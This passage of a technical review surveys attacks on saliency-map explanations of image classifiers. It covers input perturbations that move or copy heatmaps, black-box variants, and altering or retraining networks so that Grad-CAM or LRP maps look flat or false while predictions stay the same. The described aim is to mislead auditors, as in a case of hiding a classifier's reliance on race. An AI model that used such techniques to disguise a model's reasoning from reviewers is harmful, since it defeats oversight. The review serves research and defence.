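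A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The ReLU switches on when the first pixel is larger and off when the second is. The gradient map is constant on each side of the switching point and jumps when the input crosses it. Deep classifiers contain many ReLUs, and Ghorbani and colleagues argue that inputs close to such transitions are especially fragile.

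Other methods react differently to the same change:

| Method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0.5) | 0.02, 0.48 | 0, 0.50 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map flips just as the plain gradient does, because the first pixel is larger along the whole path to (1.00, 0.99) and the second is larger along the whole path to (0.99, 1.00). With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the second pixel is larger for at least 98 per cent of either path, so the map barely changes. Shapley values hardly change because they average over both orders of switching the pixels on, and whichever pixel is switched on first gets nearly all the credit. This two-pixel example is too small to rank the methods,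 but it shows how averaging over many inputs can steady a map and why it sometimes doesn't.

### How an attacker searches for the change

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker needs a computer search to find a useful change. Ghorbani and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

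Here $I(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $D$ measures how much the map has changed. They take absolute values and divide every map by its total, so that its scores add up to 1. Otherwise an attacker could raise $D$ by making all the scores larger, and the picture would look the same after rescaling. They tried three versions of $D$:

- The **top-$k$ attack** lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map, $D = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x+\delta)_i$, where $B$ is the set of those pixels.
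- The **centre-of-mass attack** moves the average position of the highlighting as far as possible, $D = \|C(x+\delta) - C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ averages the pixels' positions, weighted by their scores.
- The **region-targeted attack** raises the total score inside a region $A$ that the attacker has chosen, $D = \sum_{i \in A} I(x+\delta)_i$. Because the scores add up to 1, this is the share of all the highlighting that falls inside the region.

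The search takes small steps. At each one, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase $D$, and moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big)$$

If a step moves a value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the attacker moves it back to the limit. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps of size $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps. At the end, the attacker keeps the version with the largest $D$ among those that the network still assigns to the original class.

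ReLU networks need an extra trick. The gradient map of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is (1, 0) everywhere on one side of the switching point, so a tiny step usually leaves it unchanged, and the search has no slope to follow. During the search, the attacker therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the curve follow the ReLU's sharp bend more closely. After the search, the attacker tests the image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues found that images made this way also worked on that network.

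### What the attacks achieved on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The attacks targeted gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. The procedure guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, and the network's confidence did not change significantly either.

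Random noise alone displaces most of the top 1,000 pixels, but both attacks reduced the overlap and the rank correlation far more. The two attacks had similar effects on those measures, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps' appearance more.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack on every measure, including how far the centre of mass moved. Averaging over the path probably helps, as it did with the second baseline in the two-pixel example. The attacks still worked on it, and in a smaller experiment on 100 photographs they also worked on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which does not use gradients directly. Ghorbani and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide, but the maps were more resistant to attack than those of the larger photographs.

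An attacker will usually want to choose where the highlighting goes. In the best-known example of the region-targeted attack, SqueezeNet correctly recognises a trailer truck, and a perturbation of size 8 moves the highlighting to a cloud above the truck. This worked for all three saliency methods. Ghorbani and colleagues outlined the cloud using software that divides a picture into superpixels.

They give other examples of region-targeted attacks but no average success rate, explaining that the attack aims at a meaningful change and needs a target area for each image. This isn't entirely convincing, because the same software could have picked a region in all 512 photographs, and $D$ would then have measured the share of highlighting that reached it. The truck example shows that an attacker can sometimes move the highlighting to a chosen object, but not how often this works or whether a cloud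 is an easier target than a small patch of plain road.

The same kind of attack also works on influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring how much each training image affected it instead of producing a heatmap. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, changing each picture in a single step of size 8 to lower the influence of the three most influential training images. On average, only two of the original top five training images were still in the top five afterwards. In one case, the network became more confident in correctly labeling a sunflower, while the training images offered as the explanation changed from sunflowers to roses.

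### Copying the map of another picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker control over the whole map. The attacker picks a target map $h^t$, for example the map of a different photograph, and looks for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\big\|^2$$

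The first term is the difference between the altered image's map $h(x_{adv})$ and the target. The second is the change in the network's output $g$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight relative to the first. Because the second term covers the output for every class, it is stricter than requiring the top class to stay the same. A drop from 90 to 60 per cent "dog" would meet the condition that Ghorbani and colleagues set, but this term would penalize it. The formula does not limit how much the pixels can change, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how closely each altered image resembled the original.

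"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" describes the earlier attacks as untargeted. That is accurate for the top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks, but not for the one that moved the highlight from a truck to a cloud. The paper's own examples go further than moving a highlight. In one, the map of a dog becomes the map of a cat. In another, the target is a picture of a sentence, and the resulting map contains the readable words "this explanation was manipulated".

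Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each method:

- the gradient
- the gradient times the input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backpropagation
- LRP
- Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns on the backward pass

For each run, the researchers drew two photographs at random and altered one so that its map would match the other's. The search took 500 steps for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 for the other methods. The altered maps were very similar to their targets, and the altered photographs to the originals, as measured by SSIM, correlation and squared error. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output, measured over all the class probabilities, was about 0.001. The researchers set no threshold for a successful copy, but they published the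 results of every run so that readers could judge the resemblance.

Because the image pairs were chosen at random, this is better evidence than a few selected pictures. An attacker with enough steps and no fixed cap on the change to each pixel could make even Integrated Gradients, which was relatively resistant in the earlier experiment, copy an unrelated map. Guided Backpropagation could be made to do this too, although its maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers. A method can therefore depend little on what the network has learned and still be easy to manipulate by changing the image.

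The attack may work partly because the attacker can adjust so many values. An image has 150,528 colour values, while its map has 50,176 scores and the classifier's output has 1,000 numbers. These counts make the attack's success less surprising, but they do not prove that a small change that works exists for every photograph.

The attack gave similar results for gradient maps on three other convolutional networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked LRP on CIFAR-10 and showed two examples.

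### Why curvature makes this possible

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack with geometry. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images. For images with only two pixels, this surface is a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient points at right angles to the surface, so its direction changes as the surface bends. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves the image along this surface, which changes the gradient's direction.

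For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the contour where the output is 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The original input lies 0.01 below the corner and the altered input lies 0.01 to its left. The gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. The surfaces of a ReLU network are made of flat pieces that meet at such kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

Mathematicians measure how fast a surface bends by its principal curvatures, which give the rate at which the perpendicular direction turns as one moves along the surface. Let $\lambda_{max}$ be the one with the largest absolute value near the image. Theorem 1 concerns a network with softplus in place of ReLU and uses the gradient scaled to length 1, $h(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

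$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

where $d_g$ is the length of the shortest route between the two inputs along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In words, the map can change by at most the sharpest bend multiplied by the distance travelled, and the sharpest bend is at most proportional to $\beta$.

The proof has four steps:

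1. Differentiating a softplus network twice produces a factor of $\beta$, so the second derivatives of the output are at most $\beta \tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ is a sum of products of the sizes of the weight matrices.
2. The curvature in any direction along the surface is the second derivative in that direction divided by the length of the gradient.
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some number $c$ near the image, no curvature can exceed $\beta \tilde{C}/c$, which gives $C = \tilde{C}/c$.
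4. Adding up the turns along the shortest route gives at most the largest curvature times the length of the route.

The theorem also assumes that the surface is in one connected piece near the image, so that a route exists.

The two-pixel model is simple enough to check by hand. Replacing its ReLU with softplus gives a smooth version of the maximum, whose sharpest curvature is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. The same two inputs then have these maps:

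| Model | Map at (1.00, 0.99), scaled to length 1 | Map at (0.99, 1.00), scaled to length 1 | Distance between the maps | Limit from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | none |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.94, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.94 | 0.84 | about 1.0 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.74, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

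Reducing $\beta$ by a factor of ten reduces the limit by the same factor, which makes the map harder to move. Dombrowski and colleagues base a defence on this.

The theorem sets an upper limit on how much the map can change, but it does not prove that an attack will succeed. A high limit leaves room for a large change, but only the experiments show that an attacker can find a way to produce one and choose the resulting map. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is in effect infinite, so the theorem gives no useful limit, although two arrows of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The limit may also be far too high for a real network, because $C$ multiplies the sizes of the weights in all the layers. Ghorbani and colleagues propose using a similar product to train steadier networks, but they warn that such limits are rarely tight in practice. The theorem covers only the gradient. The attacks on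 LRP and Pattern Attribution suggest to Dombrowski and colleagues that something similar holds for those methods, but they have not proved it.

Two points can also be much farther apart along a surface than in a straight line. In the two-pixel example, the route around the corner is 0.02 long and the straight line is 0.014. If the surface folds back and forth, two photographs that look identical may be far apart along it, and their maps may have little in common.

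### Why large images are more vulnerable

Ghorbani and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the number of pixels. The change in a gradient map is roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the class score. A linear model has no second derivatives, so nobody can attack its gradient map. They then take the simplest nonlinear model, a single unit $S = q(w \cdot x)$ with a curved function $q$. A perturbation changes the score of every pixel by the same proportion:

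$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\; q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}$$

If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. The same barely visible change therefore has seven times the effect on the larger image. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were more resistant, although the two experiments also used different networks.

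In a network with a single unit, however, a perturbation changes every pixel's saliency by the same proportion, so a map that adds up to 1 stays the same. For the highlight to move, the network needs at least two units. The gradient is then a mixture of their weight patterns, $\sum_j v_j\, q'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$, where $v_j$ is the weight of unit $j$ in the score. A perturbation can change the proportions of this mixture. In the two-pixel example, the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker swaps one for the other.

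In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the direction that changes the map fastest generally differs from the one that changes the score fastest. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the map and the prediction can be fragile in orthogonal directions. An attacker can therefore often change the map a great deal without changing the predicted class.

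### Is the altered map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility lies in the network, whose sensitivities differ sharply between two images that people cannot tell apart. They do not conclude that their attacks break the methods. A gradient map applies to one particular input, and the attacker has replaced that input with another, for which the new map is correct. At (0.99, 1.00), for example, the output does respond to the second pixel and not to the first.

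They are right about the gradient, but this doesn't much help someone who reads the map as a reason for the prediction. The map at (0.99, 1.00) gives the second pixel all the importance, yet blanking that pixel lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.99. A person who sees a cloud highlighted will probably think the network needs the cloud to recognise the truck. A gradient at a single point cannot establish that, even if nobody has tampered with the image. Covering the cloud and running the classifier again would be a better test.

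In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) discuss an experiment in which a centre-of-mass attack moved the highlighting on a picture of a monarch butterfly from its wings to some leaves in the background. They write that the network thus classifies the butterfly as a monarch because of the leaves and not because of its wings. Taken literally, this claim goes beyond the experiment, which shows only that the score for the altered picture is most sensitive to small changes in the leaves. As they correctly explain, an ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while this one moves it along a contour on the same side.

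The defence of the gradient doesn't extend easily to every method. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient as it passes back through the network, so its scores don't measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If an attack changes the method's map, the new map can't be defended as a correct measure of the network's sensitivity at the altered image.

### A claim about Grad-CAM

Sarpong and Commey summarise both papers in a formal result. They state that for gradient, gradient-times-input and Grad-CAM maps of ReLU networks, the papers construct a small perturbation that nearly preserves the prediction but changes the map by at least $C$, where $C$ can be arbitrarily large. They present this as a summary of the cited constructions, not a proof of their own, but it goes further than the two papers in several ways.

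Neither paper tested Grad-CAM. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep Taylor Decomposition, and Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the six methods listed above. Grad-CAM may well be vulnerable, because it depends on gradients and feature maps, and an attacker can alter both by changing the image. But its maps are much coarser and rely on averaged gradients, so an attack on pixel-level gradients may not carry over unchanged and would need to be tested on Grad-CAM directly.

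The phrase "arbitrarily large" is a more serious problem. Both papers scale their maps to a fixed total before comparing them, which limits how much two maps can differ. Raw gradients are also limited. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that the gradient of a softplus network is never longer than the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, and the same holds for a ReLU network. Two gradients can therefore differ by at most twice that product. Dombrowski and colleagues claim that an attacker can make a map resemble an *arbitrary* target, which concerns the choice of pattern and not the size of the change.

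The statement about predictions also combines two conditions. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the predicted class stay the same, and reported separately that confidence did not change significantly. Dombrowski and colleagues penalised any change in the output. Neither paper proves that the change in output shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ while the change in the map stays large.

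### Attacks without access to the network's weights

All the searches described so far require the network's weights or a good substitute for them. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces AttaXAI, an attack that needs only the output probabilities and the maps. Like the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, it alters an image until its map fits a chosen target. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) describes the search algorithm, which keeps a probability distribution over possible perturbations, with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. It calculates the loss from the returned probabilities and maps, uses the loss to estimate a gradient, and updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

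This lets an outsider carry out the attack, but only if the system returns its maps along with its predictions. The attacker uses the maps, which are meant to help users check the model, to test perturbations. A label alone would not provide enough information.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the search altogether. For a photograph of a dog, their attack first finds the class that the network ranks second, perhaps "cat". It takes the cat photograph about which the network is most confident and uses the map of that photograph to select its most important colour values. It then blends those values into the same positions in the dog photograph:

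$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the cat photograph and the other positions stay as they were. If a value is 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture, a blend of 3 per cent changes it to 197. The attacker needs predictions and maps but no weights and no repeated steps.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no sliding filters in its main layers. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, and used Gaussian noise as a comparison. These are the changes for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, at a blend of 3 per cent:

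| Share of the cat picture's positive features used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 15.1 | 25.9 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 27.2 | 29.1 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 35.4 | 71.9 | 31.5 |
| 20% | 49.0 | 41.9 | 88.6 | 41.1 |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map more than twice as much as noise at the same settings. On ResNet-18, noise changed the map more than the attack when the attack used 5 per cent of the features or fewer, which is when an attack is hardest to see. This is an exception to Pesce and colleagues' claim that the attack significantly outperforms noise in general.

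Comparing the attack with noise at equal settings also overstates the attack's advantage, because the attack disturbs the prediction more. With 10 per cent of the features, it changed the transformer's confidence by 1.08 percentage points on average and the map by 71.9 per cent. Stronger noise that also changed the confidence by 1.08 points changed the map by 85.6 per cent. On ResNet-18, noise that lowered confidence by 1.04 points changed the map by 51.8 per cent, while the attack lowered confidence by 1.06 points and changed the map by 37.6 per cent. The stronger noise may be easier to see, so these results do not establish which is the better attack. But much of the attack's advantage in the table may come from its larger disturbance rather than the choice of cat features.

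The measure would also record a change of 100 per cent if every score in a map doubled, although the two maps would look identical after rescaling. Unlike the attack in the truck example, EXIAA does not steer the highlighting to a chosen place, even if it changes the pattern greatly. It can disrupt a map with little computation, and its results suggest that moving from convolutional networks to transformers does not make maps steadier. Pesce and colleagues note that the transformer's predictions were less affected than those of ResNet-18, while its maps changed more.

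Researchers have also extended region-targeted and map-copying attacks to newer settings. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that moves the highlighting to a chosen region while keeping the prediction, and another by Ajalloeian and colleagues that achieves a similar effect with sparse changes to the input. The paper itself studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. It reports that an attacker can steer CLIP's maps towards a target while its predictions stay the same, and presents this as the first systematic demonstration for such a model. Earlier security research on CLIP had mostly tested whether attackers could change its predictions, which would not detect an attack that leaves the predictions unchanged.

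## How can changing the model make its maps uniform or irrelevant?

Someone who controls a classifier, such as its supplier, can change all its saliency maps, including those of future photographs, by altering the network once, whereas an outsider has to compute a new perturbation for every photograph. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, defines model manipulation as a change to a model that alters its explanations throughout a dataset while its predictions stay nearly the same.

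Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a developer who finds that his income classifier relies on race. Instead of fixing the classifier, he retrains it so that its maps no longer show the problem, then submits it to a regulator who has neither the original model nor the training data. When they tried this on a standard set of income records, the retrained classifier's map no longer gave high importance to race and sex, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, give a less sinister motive: a company may want to distribute a model without revealing how it works.

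### Drowning out the original map

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. Viering and colleagues add a feature map whose values and weight are so large that the others hardly affect the sum. They then cancel its effect on the class scores.

Take a network with a single 2-by-2 feature map, (2, 0, 0, 0), whose class score is the sum of the four cells. The score is 2, the weight of the feature map is 1, and the heatmap is (2, 0, 0, 0), with all the highlighting in one corner. Now add a second feature map that is 100 in every cell for every picture, and let each cell count towards the score with a weight of 100. This raises the score by 4 × 100 × 100 = 40,000, so we also add a constant of −40,000, and the score is 2 again. But a constant has no gradient, so Grad-CAM ignores it and still gives the new feature map its weight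 of 100:

$$1 \times (2, 0, 0, 0) + 100 \times (100, 100, 100, 100) = (10002, 10000, 10000, 10000)$$

Dividing by the largest value gives 1 in the first cell and 0.9998 in the others, which looks perfectly flat on a screen.

Whether the map looks flat depends on how the software rescales it. If the software stretches the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, this restores the original map, (1, 0, 0, 0). An attacker can prevent this by adding a pattern instead of a constant.

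Viering and colleagues worked with VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. To make the map flat, they added a 513th filter that always outputs 100, whatever the picture. They connected it to the next layer with weights of 100 and lowered that layer's bias terms by the same total. In a second version, they put a smiley into the extra feature map, so the explanation for every photograph was a smiley.

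A map that never changes is suspicious, so their third version produces a different one for each photograph. A small network with random weights turns the photograph into a meaningless pattern, which goes into the extra feature map. A sawtooth function connects this feature map to the class scores. The function rises with a slope of 100 but drops back to zero before it exceeds 0.01. Grad-CAM weights feature maps by slope, so it gives the pattern a large weight, although the pattern can never change a score by more than 0.01.

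These are the results on the ImageNet validation set. The distance is the absolute difference between the map that Viering and colleagues wanted and the one they got, after dividing each map by its largest value:

| Network | Accuracy | Largest change in score | Distance from the intended map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-16 | 0.71592 | – | – |
| Flat map | 0.71594 | 0.01713 | 0.00513 |
| Fixed image (smiley) | 0.71594 | 0.00454 | 0.01079 |
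| Semi-random map | 0.71592 | 0.00000 | 0.05932 |

Accuracy changes by one photograph in 50,000. In theory, the first two manipulated networks give exactly the same scores as the original, and Viering and colleagues attribute the small differences to rounding errors. They also built a network that gives the original map unless a chosen pattern appears in the picture.

### Is Grad-CAM broken?

Viering and colleagues write that Grad-CAM has proved useful for normally trained models and was not designed for models like theirs. But they add that their networks are legitimate classifiers with almost the same accuracy as the original, so a valid explanation of them ought to exist. Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed a rule called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that always give the same outputs to receive the same map. The original VGG-16 and the version altered to produce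 a flat map are two such networks (apart from rounding), yet Grad-CAM gives them completely different maps.

An auditor can check the flat-map network with RISE or LIME, which use only a network's inputs and outputs, so their maps would match those of the original network. A pixel-level gradient map would also stay the same, because changing a pixel has no effect on a feature map that is always 100. The semi-random version is harder to check with gradients because its extra pattern depends on the pixels, and the steep sawtooth passes that dependence on to the gradient. Viering and colleagues therefore suspect that other gradient methods are vulnerable too, but they tested only Grad-CAM.

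Their attack is also visible to anyone who inspects the architecture, because it adds a filter, and the semi-random version adds an entire branch. The researchers expected that an attacker could hide the same trick inside an unchanged architecture, because large networks have many redundant weights. Heo and colleagues, working at about the same time, changed only the weights.

### Retraining a network to give a false map

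Heo and colleagues start with a trained network and continue its training with a second objective. The first term of the loss keeps the network accurate, and the second penalises it for giving the wrong kind of map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{fooling}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the false map more priority over accuracy. They tried four versions of the second term:

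- **Location fooling** makes every map resemble a fixed mask, such as a frame around the edge of the picture, by penalising the squared difference between the two.
- **Top-$k$ fooling** and **centre-of-mass fooling** have the same aims as the attacks of those names by Ghorbani and colleagues, but the attacker adjusts the weights instead of the picture.
- **Active fooling** swaps the maps of two classes, so that the evidence for "African elephant" appears on a fire engine and the other way round.

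The false maps appear even on photographs that the attacker never used in training.

They retrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet, targeting either Grad-CAM or LRP, and counted how often the resulting maps met a threshold for success on 10,000 validation photographs. They chose the thresholds themselves, so the percentages are most useful for comparing methods. For location fooling, they were:

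| Network | Method targeted in training | Grad-CAM fooled (%) | LRP fooled (%) | Gradient fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |

(All three kinds of map in the table come from a late layer of the network, as is usual for Grad-CAM, and not from the pixels.)

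In Heo and colleagues' experiments, an attack on one method did not reliably carry over to others, although they emphasise the transfer. Across the first three objectives and all three networks, training against LRP fooled Grad-CAM on more than half of the photographs in three cases out of nine, and training against Grad-CAM fooled LRP that often in only one. An auditor who makes both kinds of map will therefore often find that they disagree. But different methods often disagree about networks nobody has tampered with too, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering.

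Swapping the maps of two classes worked best on VGG19. The test used 200 composite pictures containing both elephants and fire engines. Training against LRP swapped the LRP maps in about 95 per cent of these pictures and the Grad-CAM maps in 96.5 per cent. On DenseNet121, no version succeeded in more than 4 per cent of the pictures, although some maps had visibly changed.

Retraining lowers accuracy more than adding the feature map did. Heo and colleagues put the loss at around 2 percentage points, but it ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.0 per cent, or about 1,550 more errors on 50,000 photographs. A customer who had the original network would notice the drop, but the regulator in the income example does not have it, and 73 per cent would not look suspicious on its own.

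### Did the retrained network change its reasons?

The new map would be correct if retraining had made the network use the edge of the picture. Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining causes such a change, using a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels in its Grad-CAM maps. They disturbed parts of 10,000 photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. The output fell almost equally fast in both networks when the order came from the original network's maps. With the order from the retrained network's own maps, it fell more slowly than with a random order. The retrained network was apparently still using the same parts of the picture as before, and its new maps highlighted parts that mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

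This is stronger evidence of a false map than the input attacks provided, because the picture is unchanged and the map fails a test of what people use it for. Ghorbani and colleagues could argue that their altered gradient map was correct for the altered picture. However, Heo and colleagues reported the test for only one network and one objective.

The manipulation was also hard to remove. Adding random noise to the weights of a fooled ResNet50 did not restore the original maps before it reduced the network's accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly, did not prevent location fooling. Grad-CAM was easy to fool even though it had passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. Passing that test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, which the attacker chooses here.

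SmoothGrad resisted manipulation better in one experiment. To get a convincing false SmoothGrad map from VGG19, Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 per cent of its top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses). They suggest that averaging gradients over many points makes a method harder to fool. But in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) repeated the attack with ResNet-18 on digits, chest X-rays and faces. They trained the network so that its plain gradient highlighted the top left corner, and the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became unreadable as well, with no loss of accuracy. Their tasks had ten classes at most, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. An easier task may allow a network's gradients to change more without reducing accuracy, although neither team tested this.

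### Changing the scores but not the probabilities

One reason why these attacks cost so little accuracy is that a class score contains information the classifier never uses. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score without changing a single probability, because it cancels in the softmax:

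$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

If "dog" has a score of 5, "cat" 3 and "car" 1, adding 10 to each gives 15, 13 and 11, and the probability of "dog" is still about 87 per cent. If the amount added is a function $g$ of the picture, the probabilities still stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of $g$. Since $g$ can be any function with a gradient, whoever chooses it can give the map almost any pattern.

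A uniform map is one of the easiest to make. The linear model with three pixels had the gradient (3, −1, 0.5). If its score is one of several class scores and we add 1,000 times the sum of the pixels to each of them, the gradient becomes (1003, 999, 1000.5). After rescaling, the three values are within half a per cent of each other, and every probability is unchanged. Choosing $g = -S_{\text{dog}}$ makes the map for "dog" completely blank, because the dog score is then 0 for every picture and its gradient is zero everywhere. The scores for "cat" and "car" become −2 and −4, so the classifier still predicts "dog" with 87 per cent confidence.

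The semi-random attack on VGG-16 uses the same loophole. Its sawtooth function adds an equal amount to every class score, so it cannot change the probabilities.

Using scores instead of probabilities, as Simonyan and colleagues did, therefore has a drawback, because the map then includes whatever the scores have in common. This trick doesn't affect gradients of the probabilities or of the training loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), but Srinivas and Fleuret show that these gradients can be manipulated too. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the slope can change by 1,000.

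Gradient maps of ordinary networks often outline the object, which is puzzling if the gradients of the scores can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores also contain an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like, and that the gradient map reflects this model instead of the differences between classes. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and made the implicit model more realistic in some networks and less in others. Networks with more realistic implicit models had clearer maps, which were also better at identifying pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy. These maps even identified such pixels for an ordinary network better than that network's own gradient maps did.

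The experiment supports the proposal but doesn't settle it. A network that Srinivas and Fleuret trained only to have small gradients, with no term for realism, did about as well, so smoother scores might account for some of the improvement. If the proposal is right, a normally trained network can have a map that outlines a husky well but contains little information about why the network scored "husky" above "flute". They advise against using maps based on the gradients of class scores.

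### Comparing a class with its rivals

Subtracting one class score from another removes anything the two have in common. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) apply this to Grad-CAM. They replace the class score in the formula with its lead over the other classes, which in their main version is the lead over the average of the other $C - 1$ scores:

$$\Delta_c = S_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k \ne c} S_k$$

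For the dog, this is 5 − (3 + 1)/2 = 3. Adding 10 to all three scores gives 15 − 12, which is also 3.

To test the remedy, they trained networks to highlight the border of every picture. Their target map has 7 by 7 cells, with 28 cells around the border set to 1 and the rest to 0. They chose 28 so that the map would be as spread out as a normal one. They measured spread by entropy, which is $\ln 28 \approx 3.33$ for this map. Earlier work had found an average entropy of 3.35 for the maps of some networks whose training included human annotations of important regions. A completely uniform map would have an entropy of $\ln 49 \approx 3.89$, so an automatic check for unusually flat maps might catch it but would pass the border map.

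The first task was to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printouts and patterned contact lenses. Networks trained to highlight the edges scored 0.977, and networks trained on human annotations of the important regions scored 0.972, so producing false maps did not lower the score. In the published examples, Grad-CAM highlights the edges, while DiffGradCAM highlights relevant parts of the eye.

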